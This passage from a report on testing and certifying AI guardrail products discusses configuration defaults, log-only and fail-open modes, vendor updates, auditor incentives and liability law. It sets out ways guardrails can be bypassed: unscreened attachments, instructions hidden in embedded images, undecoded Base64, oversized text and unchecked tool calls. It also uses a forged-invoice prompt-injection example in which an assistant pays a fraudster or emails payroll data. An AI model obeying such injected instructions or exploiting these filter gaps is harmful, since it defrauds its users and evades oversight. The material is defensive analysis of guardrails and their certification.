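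Turbot's *Control*, the documentation for a tool that manages cloud settings, lists 11 separate strength settings and a choice of two tiers for Bedrock's content filters. With four strengths for each setting, that makes more than 8 million combinations, before the customer adds banned words or forbidden topics. The default is Medium for harmful content and High for prompt attacks, on the Classic tier. Customers who need broader language coverage have to switch to the Standard tier, so a test of the default settings might not describe the product they use. Google tested Model Armor's main filters in nine languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

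In log-only mode, a guardrail records violations but lets them through. AWS and Google recommend it for trying out settings, and AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* presents it as an ordinary menu choice. An early 2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, however, requires customers to get approval before they turn filters off or use them only to label content.

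Customers can also end up in log-only mode without choosing it. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives a command that turns on screening for a project's calls to Gemini, Google's language model. The command starts Model Armor in log-only mode, and the customer must run a second command to make it block. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says log-only mode is useful only if the customer has also enabled a separate logging service. A customer who ran only the first command would have a guardrail that blocked nothing and might leave no record of what it found.

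A developer who copies one of Google's code examples gets a stricter filter than Google recommends for general content. The example sets all four adjustable categories of harmful content to "Low and above", although Google's overview recommends against that level because it blocks too much harmless material.

A company's security team can set minimum requirements, which Google calls floor settings, but other staff may be able to override them. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that a project's own settings take precedence over the organisation's, and that a project can disable inherited settings. Settings attached to an individual request also override the floor. Google rejects new templates (saved groups of settings) that are weaker than the floor, but weaker templates created before the floor can stay in use. Since October 2026, organisations have also been able to require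 particular filters in all new or updated templates through a separate policy system.

### Text that appears before the check finishes

Many applications stream a model's reply, showing each piece as the model writes it. By default, Bedrock holds back each piece until its guardrail has scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode, which sends text to the user immediately and scans it in the background. Once the guardrail finds a violation, it blocks the rest, but the user may already have read the harmful part. Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in this mode, so the user could see a bank account number that the default mode would have hidden.

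Azure has a similar option, an asynchronous filter. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends it where speed is critical, and recommends the default filter for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. A laboratory that counts a late detection as a block would overstate the protection, because the user may already have read the text.

Speed matters more for AI agents because they may need many checks. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. If an agent makes 20 tool calls, and the guardrail checks each call and its result one after another, the checks add two to four seconds. Some customers will accept that delay, but others will be tempted to remove checks.

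### What vendors can change

AWS periodically updates the models behind Bedrock Guardrails, and the updates apply automatically. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails, but does not mention advance notice or a way to keep the old model.

Bedrock's numbered guardrail versions could easily mislead a certifier. AWS's *Test your guardrail* defines a version as a snapshot of the customer's configuration. The thresholds in version 1 stay the same, but the classifier that produces the scores may change. A certificate for "version 1" would therefore identify the settings but not the classifier.

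Google used to change its classifiers in place too. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record that on 31 March 2026 it changed its prompt injection filter to reduce false positives and false negatives, but they give no figures for either. In May it introduced numbered filter versions, and customers can now select one. Customers who don't select one get "Stable", a label that Google periodically moves to a newer version. *Set the filter version*, also from Google Cloud, says the replaced version remains available for 90 days. After that, Model Armor uses the current Stable version for any template that still specifies the old one.

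Google gave customers more than six weeks' notice of the first such change, but they could not plan around a specific date. On 3 August it announced that version 3 would become Stable on 31 August. On 2 September, after that date had passed, it changed the deadline to 25 September, and most regions switched on 18 September. The service's responses also include the filter version and, in the last 30 days before that version is retired, a warning.

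Even a version number does not always identify one classifier. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history*, Google upgraded version 3's harmful-content filter in July, two months after the version's release, and updated the prompt injection filter in version 4 in November, after releasing that version in September. Neither change came with a new version number. Both versions were then labeled "Latest", which Google describes as frequently updated. Google also improved prompt injection detection for e-mails and documents in version 3 and later in October, after version 3 had become Stable in most regions. The version numbers do not cover the filters for sensitive data and malicious web addresses.

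The classifier can also depend on location. When most regions moved to version 3, "Stable" in Seoul still meant version 1. A company with offices in Seoul and London could use the same settings in both and get different verdicts on the same prompt.

A guardrail's version can be easier to identify when customers run the software themselves. Lakera's *Container version* (2026) announces a retrained prompt injection model in release 2.0.474 of its container, a software package that customers can install on their own servers. A customer who keeps a copy of that release can keep using its model, so a laboratory and a customer can at least check that they have the same model. The release also contained three security fixes, which a customer who stayed on the previous release would have missed.

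### Traffic that never reaches the filter

Suppose a filter has a miss rate of 1%, but 5% of an application's traffic bypasses it. The system misses everything in the 5% and one in a hundred violations in the rest:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595, or 5.95%

The system's miss rate is nearly six times the figure on the certificate. A filter that missed a tenth as much would reduce it only to about 5.1%, while cutting the share of traffic that bypasses the filter to 1% would reduce it to about 2%. The customer would therefore gain far more from finding that traffic than from buying a better filter.

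The calculation assumes that violations are equally common in filtered and unfiltered traffic, but attackers who discover the unfiltered route will prefer it. If half of all violations take that route, the system misses 50.5% of them, even if the route carries only a small share of the traffic.

File attachments can bypass some filters. Google's built-in integration of Model Armor with Gemini does not screen documents such as PDFs. If the manufacturing firm had built its accounts assistant on this integration, the forged invoice would have reached the model unchecked. Model Armor can scan PDFs if the application sends them to it separately. Even then, it does not screen images embedded in files, so the fraudster could put the instruction in one.

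Model Armor has other limits that a customer might not expect. It examines each message without the earlier conversation and does not decode text encoded in formats such as Base64. It skips files and text larger than 4 MB. If a shorter text exceeds a filter's length limit and the filter finds nothing malicious, the filter reports that it skipped detection. An application that blocks only when the filter reports a match would let this text through. Until February 2026, Model Armor also skipped requests where the application had specified one language and the service detected another.

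More gaps appear when a company connects a guardrail through a gateway, software that passes traffic between applications and outside services. A gateway may have its own default settings:

- Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* checks only the input by default, so customers have to turn on screening of the model's replies.
- MuleSoft does not apply Azure's filter to streamed replies, which pass through unchanged.
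- LiteLLM cannot scan an attachment if the request contains only a link to the file. It blocks such requests by default, but customers can let them through.

Two layers of protection can also interfere with each other. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends disabling Google's floor settings if they conflict with its own plugin, because they fail in some modes, such as streaming. This may be sensible for traffic that passes through Kong, but it would also remove any protection the floor gave to applications that call Gemini directly.

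### Text checks that do not see tool actions

An AI agent can do harm without producing a harmful reply. According to AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, Bedrock's ordinary guardrails check the model's input and output, but not the details the agent passes to a tool. What a tool returns can also influence the agent before those guardrails have checked it. In the invoice example, the assistant could therefore send the payment and then give a harmless reply saying it had finished.

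AWS provides sample code to fill these gaps. The code checks the user's message before the model runs, the text in a tool call before the tool runs, and the tool's result before the agent uses it. The tool-call check examines only simple text values, so it skips a payment amount stored as a number or account details stored in a nested structure. A developer could easily extend it, but a filter for harmful content would still not flag a well-formed account number. AWS also suggests adding exact checks, such as lists of permitted values, which could establish whether the account belongs to the supplier.

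Vendors are adding more ways to check agents. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an API that lets developers run checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leaks separately. They can put a suitable check at each step, but they can also leave one out. Microsoft offers checks on agents' tool calls and tool responses, both still in preview. A certificate based on chat prompts would not cover either kind of check, even if the same classifier performed it.

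### When the filter does not answer

When a guardrail service is overloaded or unreachable, the application has to either reject the request ("fail closed") or continue without the check ("fail open"). Google's integration of Model Armor with Gemini fails open if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally leave prompts or responses unscreened.

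Other products let the customer decide what happens when the guardrail doesn't respond. By default, MuleSoft's gateway waits five seconds for Bedrock Guardrails and then rejects the request, but the customer can change the waiting time or let traffic through. A hospital might reasonably block unchecked requests to an assistant that gives medical advice, but allow them for one that helps staff find a meeting room.

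Brief random failures would add little to the miss rate. If a filter is unavailable for 0.1% of requests, or about nine hours a year at constant traffic, a 1% miss rate rises to about 1.1%. The danger is greater if an attacker can cause a failure or wait for one. A laboratory could test what happens during a failure by disconnecting the guardrail, but the result would apply only to the settings of the application tested.

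Customers may not notice that a filter has failed. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing software, warns that a normal reply from the model does not prove that Google's filter ran. It recommends that customers log skipped and failed checks separately from clean results. Otherwise, they could mistake a broken filter for an absence of attacks.

### Faults in installed guardrails

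The change log for Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* plugin records two bugs that stopped part of a guardrail from working while it was installed and switched on. In December 2025 Kong fixed a bug that had kept the plugin from detecting violations found by Google's sensitive-data filter. The filter could have correctly identified a customer's card number, and the plugin would have ignored the result. In August 2026 Kong fixed another bug, which had prevented its guardrail plugins from extracting the prompt text from some requests in OpenAI's format.

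Kong does not say in its notes how many customers the bugs affected or whether anyone exploited them, so the notes are evidence of a weak point, not of actual harm. A laboratory that tested Google's filter directly would not have found either bug. Claude Code had a similar gap in the file edits that its classifier did not check, although in that case one company made both the agent and the guardrail.

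An update to the guardrail can also cause problems in the software around it. In April 2026 Kong changed its plugin to block by default when it receives a result from a Model Armor filter it does not recognise. This is safer, but when Google adds a filter, the plugin could start blocking a customer's traffic before the customer has heard of the new filter.

### What happened when IBM's detectors met real submissions

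The vendors' manuals list the available settings but not how many customers use each one. IBM has published some results from its own use of OneShield, the guardrail system described earlier. It ran the detectors on more than 1,200 submissions to InstructLab, a project that lets the public contribute training examples for language models. A team of about ten people reviewed the submissions and confirmed violations in 8.25% of them.

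DeLuca and colleagues compare the self-harm detector's results on its test set with those on the submissions, which consisted of background passages, questions and answers:

| Text | Share of flags that were correct | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test set | 96% | 2.0% |
| Submitted passages | 38% | 0.24% |
| Submitted questions | 30% | 0.32% |
| Submitted answers | 35% | 0.18% |

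The detector flagged a smaller share of harmless text than it had in the test. But about two-thirds of its flags were wrong, because self-harm was far rarer in the submissions than in the test set.

The paper also reports that the detector caught every case of self-harm in the submissions. But its percentages are consistent with as few as 3 real cases among the passages, 8 among the questions and 6 among the answers. If the questions contained only 8 cases, catching them all would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 31%. Wrong flags also did less harm than they would in a chatbot, because the system held submissions for human review instead of rejecting them.

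### When customer tuning beats the tested settings

Some customers should depart from the tested configuration, because they know their own traffic and a laboratory does not. Take the invented classifier from the start of this report, in an office where one prompt in a thousand breaks the policy. For every 10,000 prompts, the two higher thresholds give these results on average:

| Threshold | Violations missed | Acceptable prompts blocked |
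| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 100 |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets through 1.5 more violations and avoids about 400 wrong blocks. The higher threshold is better unless a miss harms the office more than about 270 times as much as a wrong block. Missing a fraudulent payment could easily do that much harm, though missing a rude message probably wouldn't. A laboratory that certified the product only at 0.5 would have tested the wrong setting for an office worried mainly about rude messages.

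To find such settings, Google recommends that customers start with fairly permissive levels, test them on a representative set of good and bad prompts, and then adjust each category separately. It also recommends that they keep monitoring the filter and give users a way to report wrong blocks. In September 2026 Google added a preview feature that lets customers write rules to prevent recurring false alarms. A security company could use it to stop the filter from blocking the company's training material, although a rule that is too broad might also let real attacks through.

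IBM went further and used its own traffic to train its self-harm detector. It ran an early version on logs of its staff's use of language models, had people check the flagged items, and added the false alarms to the training data as examples of harmless text. This is a sensible way to adapt a classifier to where it is used. But neither IBM's paper nor Google's guidance gives error rates from before and after tuning, so they do not show how much tuning helps customers.

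A vendor's automatic updates can also improve on the tested product. According to Google, its November update to version 4 catches more indirect prompt injections and more attacks involving tool calls. A customer who stays on version 3 to match a certificate would miss these improvements, much like an agency that keeps a validated cryptographic module instead of installing a patch. But a customer who moves to version 4 may have to repeat the tuning, because a threshold chosen for the old classifier may give a different balance of errors with the new one.

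## Who pays the certifier, and what that does to results

Under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays the testing laboratory. Guardrail vendors do the same when they commission a test, as F5 did. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to one that fails fewer. Nobody appears to have measured how this affects guardrail results, so the best evidence comes from other fields, including pollution auditors in India and a company that certified websites.

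### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private firm each year for an environmental audit. The firm's staff visit three times to measure emissions, then report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

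Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They picked about half at random and changed the audit system for them:

| | Usual system | Trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
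| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |

Near the end of the second year, second teams also took readings at some factories under the usual system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of factories over the limit for airborne particles, but the second teams found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Such false reports were about 80% less common in the trial group.

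Some firms worked in both groups, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a trial factory than at one that had hired them, so the trial's results were not simply due to it attracting more honest firms.

Trial factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the behavior of the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. With the top 0.5% of readings capped, it was 0.14 standard deviations.

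Because Duflo and colleagues changed everything at once, they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the trial group when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that some parts would have done little alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the extra money, and an auditor chosen by the factories would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

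Accredited security laboratories should not be expected to produce 29% false results, because government reviewers question them about their FIPS reports, whereas Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a token review. Repeat checks would also be much cheaper for guardrails, since a second laboratory could rerun a fifth of the prompts without visiting anyone. But a pollution reading has a true value, while a guardrail laboratory has to use its judgement about prompts, labels and settings. It could favour a client without falsifying anything. Rerunning the same prompts would not reveal this, so the second laboratory would have to write some of its own.

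### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified sites with about half a million others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new e-mail address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on test computers and looked for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, found these rates among popular sites:

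| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine, a rival | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without. The gap may be smaller, because Edelman found that 3.4% of the 1,554 sites on TRUSTe's whole membership list were untrustworthy. But the gap remained when he accounted for sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

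The seals may have been accurate. A site could send any number of e-mails and bundle advertising software with its downloads and still comply with TRUSTe's rules, though visitors probably expected more of a certified site. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. All of this can be true if untrustworthy sites are especially keen to apply, which economists call adverse selection. An easy guardrail test could attract weak products in the same way, because their vendors have the most to gain from a certificate.

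Payment by the applicant can't fully explain TRUSTe's result, since BBBOnLine charged similar fees. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association with its own standards. Its 1% rate looks better, but three sites are too few for confidence, and among sites with forms or downloads Edelman's estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine had a backlog, issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants, so a strict certifier may struggle to find enough customers.

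TRUSTe also did little to police the sites it had certified. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and required no site to change anything as a result. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, although its website promised a review every year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to report more about its work on children's privacy. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it certifies companies.

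TRUSTe said it had skipped fewer than 10% of its reviews, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that its chief executive, Chris Babel, regretted the lapses but described them as isolated. Even if TRUSTe's figure is right, website visitors could not tell which seals were up to date. A guardrail scheme that promises quarterly tests could avoid this problem by publishing the date of each test.

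### Shopping for a laboratory

Security evaluation did not always work this way. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) cites a 1970 report for the US Defense Department, in which a group under Willis Ware recommended that inspectors work for the organisation responsible for the system, which would suffer if the system failed. The NSA later followed this approach, evaluating products itself under the Orange Book. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 moved the work to commercial laboratories.

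Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. A government body is supposed to keep this from lowering standards, since it decides whether to grant the certificate and can revoke a poor laboratory's licence. However, the researchers knew of no revocation, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business. These complaints are anecdotal, and the laboratories had an interest in making them, but they are what one would expect if vendors choose lenient laboratories.

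Neither safeguard worked for one of the insecure card terminals described earlier. No government body had reviewed its evaluation, and the researchers could not find out which licensed laboratory had done it, which anyone would need to know to revoke that laboratory's licence.

Vendors can also choose what the laboratory examines. IBM's 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, held a FIPS 140 certificate at level 4, the highest. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the banking software that controlled how staff could use the keys. In 2001 researchers found a way to extract the keys through that software in about two days, without opening the device.

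A vendor can also gain from shopping when every laboratory is honest and equally strict. Suppose each laboratory writes 100 independent attacks and passes a filter that misses none of them. A filter with a true miss rate of 1.6% has a 0.984¹⁰⁰, or 20%, chance of passing at any one laboratory. If the vendor tries four, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, or 59%

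The vendor can then advertise the pass and keep quiet about any failures. If the laboratories all used the same attacks, a deterministic filter would get the same result everywhere and the chance would stay at 20%. In practice, the chance would probably be somewhere in between.

Shopping among laboratories also makes a certificate less informative. Suppose half the filters on the market are good and pass 90% of the time, and half are poor and pass 20% of the time. If each vendor can use only one laboratory, 18% of certified filters are poor. If each vendor can try up to four, 37% are poor, even though no laboratory has lowered its standards.

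Longer tests help a lot. With 300 attacks instead of 100, the filter with the 1.6% miss rate has a 0.8% chance of passing at one laboratory and about a 3% chance of passing at least one of four. But longer tests would not help if one laboratory used easier attacks, since vendors would find out which one and go there. A scheme could require vendors to register each test before it starts and list every attempt on the certificate. This requirement matters more for guardrails than for cryptographic modules, because a vendor whose filter runs as an online service could have four laboratories test it within weeks.

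In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend standard contract terms to stop AI developers from shopping for lenient auditors. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but these proposals would mostly restrict such organisations.

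### Who can publish a bad result

A laboratory that publishes a result against the vendor's wishes may have to defend it in court. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued the original NSS Labs, a testing laboratory that closed in 2020, to stop it from releasing a test of CrowdStrike's Falcon software. CrowdStrike argued that the test was incomplete and that NSS had obtained the software improperly. A judge refused to block publication, and NSS published a poor rating for Falcon. In 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent testing. The defendants denied the accusation.

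NSS and CrowdStrike settled in 2019. NSS retracted its results, acknowledging that they were inaccurate and that it had not properly turned on Falcon's prevention features. Because the settlement was confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the cost of litigation influenced the retraction. If the test was as flawed as NSS eventually said, CrowdStrike had good reason to object, and a dispute procedure like the one in SecureIQLab's plan might have resolved the disagreement for less money. But a small laboratory that has seen such a case may hesitate to publish an unfavorable result even when it is accurate.

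Contracts can settle some of these questions in advance. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced agreements with outside evaluators. These cover AI models and the companies' safety practices, not guardrail products, but they are recent examples of how a developer and an evaluator can divide control over publication:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
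| Announced | October | November |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | On site, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information |

METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

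OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but also argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

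The OpenAI agreements do include one right that a guardrail laboratory should want. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limitations of its work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's announcement of its six-week pilot, set out what Transluce expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. A similar right would allow a guardrail laboratory to tell buyers that a vendor had refused to let it test file attachments.

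METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read the private version of the report, which said a speed-up of more than two was plausible. A calculation from one indicator gave 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received METR's conclusion without the evidence. METR was able to correct a misleading impression, but readers had no way to check its reasoning.

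The right to publish results is less useful if the evaluator needs the company's business. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Of Anthropic's evaluators, METR seems to meet this standard better than Accenture, which also has a business partnership with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude.

### Evidence that vendor-paid testing can work

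Vendors have the money to pay for testing and the strongest reason to want it done. Defenders of the present system argue that accreditation, reputation and government oversight keep laboratories honest. The FIPS figures give this argument some support, since laboratories that vendors chose and paid still found security flaws in 61% of modules. But those vendors could fix the flaws and then get their certificates, so an honest report did them little harm. A guardrail laboratory may face more pressure if it finds a high miss rate that the vendor can't quickly reduce.

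Reputation may help too. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from a companion study that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also describe contrary evidence from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Reputation also has less effect when customers rarely learn that a result was wrong, as when a guardrail misses attacks that nobody notices.

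The evidence for oversight is better. Auditors in Gujarat reported more accurately on ordinary factories when a second team had recently checked one of the ordinary factories they audited, although the researchers call this finding tentative. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit. Accreditation would therefore probably work better if the accreditor regularly repeated some of a laboratory's tests as well as reviewing its procedures.

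This need not be very expensive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. A guardrail scheme could collect a flat fee from every vendor, assign laboratories at random and pay a second laboratory to recheck a sample of results. Vendors would still fund the testing, but they could no longer reward a lenient laboratory with more work. Random assignment would help less if only two or three laboratories qualified, because each would soon know all the vendors, and the laboratories would regularly be rechecking one another's results.

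## Certification as a legal and contractual defence

Suppose an instruction hidden in an invoice makes the manufacturing firm's AI assistant e-mail the payroll records to a fraudster. The employees sue the firm, and the firm blames the company that sold it the guardrail. Both companies may cite the guardrail's certificate in their defence. How much it helps depends on which law applies and what the two companies promised each other.

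### How a certificate can shift blame

The strongest protection is a defence written into statute. Ohio enacted one for data breaches in 2018, now in the Ohio Revised Code under *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. A company that qualifies is "entitled to an affirmative defense" against tort claims (claims for wrongful harm other than breach of contract) that poor security led to the breach. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true, but the defendant has to prove it. The company must follow a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The law firm Vorys' summary, *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, describes the Act as an incentive to adopt such programmes. The Act does not require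 a certificate, and a guardrail certificate would not be enough, because the defence depends on the company's whole programme.

Texas's AI law, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, includes a recognised-framework defence. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, which include testing, such as adversarial testing, and an internal review if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law firm Baker Botts lists compliance with a framework as a defence in itself, but the statute's awkward wording seems to require that the defendant also found the violation. The defence would not help against the employees, since only the Texas attorney general can bring cases under this law. Most of the law's bans also concern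 intentional conduct, such as designing an AI system to encourage self-harm, so a guardrail's failure to catch an attack would rarely violate it.

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Article 42 creates a similar presumption for cybersecurity certificates issued under EU schemes, which could in time include EUCC. A certificate for a guardrail alone would cover at most part of what a high-risk system has to do. Companies will not need either presumption until the high-risk duties apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National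 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

These presumptions help a company with regulators, but they do not determine whether it owes anyone compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts applying it must consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product was defective, but a manufacturer that met those requirements can still be held liable.

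A company can offer a certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care, even without a special statute. American courts have long accepted evidence of this kind without treating it as decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed reports of a storm and lost their barges in it. Few tugs had radios then, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A guardrail vendor that met every published standard could be held liable for the same reason.

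A certificate can also be a condition of a sale. US federal agencies must buy validated cryptography, and since November 2025 the Defense Department has been phasing in a rule that companies need a specified cybersecurity status to win certain contracts. An official who buys from the approved list is unlikely to be blamed for the choice. But a contractor that misstates its compliance can owe up to three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over such allegations. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 on a security self-assessment, and a consultant later put the score at −142.

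Insurers can use certificates in a similar way when they ask about a company's security measures before agreeing to cover it. Under Illinois law, an insurer can void a policy if a false statement in the application materially affected its decision to accept the risk. Travelers sued on this basis in 2022, alleging that an electronics manufacturer had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The companies agreed to cancel the policy, so the court never ruled on the claim. A firm that told its insurer it used a certified guardrail, but had left the guardrail in log-only mode, could face a similar claim. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require AI developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for them.

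### California moves from immunity to evidence

California's SB 813 originally offered certified AI unusually broad legal protection. Under the March 2025 version, a private body approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence against all claims except those of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

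The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), applies the bill's certification defence to a hypothetical company that buys certified software for self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. After this criticism, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with contrary evidence.

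That version stalled too. Axios' *Independent AI safety panels* (October 2025) reported that Fathom would try again in California and other states. Companies would still volunteer for certification to a heightened standard of care and get some protection from liability in return, but Fathom expected to change the type of protection.

The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no defence or presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts could already treat audits in much the same way, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed the original bill. An audit could also help the claimant, for example if it warned about unscreened attachments and the vendor ignored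 the warning, then was sued over a forged invoice.

The scheme is voluntary. Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for approving "independent verification organisations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria does not mean the state endorses any AI system. A companion law on registering AI auditors passed on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

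### Verification bills in other states

| State | Status | Effect of verification in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Law; rules due by January 2028 | Relevant, but not conclusive |
| Connecticut | Law; pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 | Admissible only in private suits over injury or property damage |
| Ohio | Bill; House committee hearings in March 2026 | Presumption against liability |
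| Virginia | Law ordering a study | None yet |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is the closest to California's original plan. It would create "a rebuttable presumption against liability" if a licensed organisation had verified the AI product against the risk that caused the injury. To overcome it, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of specific misconduct, such as recklessness or lying to the verifier, and would have to show that this misconduct caused the harm. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, nor would careless work by the verifier, so an honest vendor would keep its protection even if the verifier had approved an ineffective guardrail after a superficial test.

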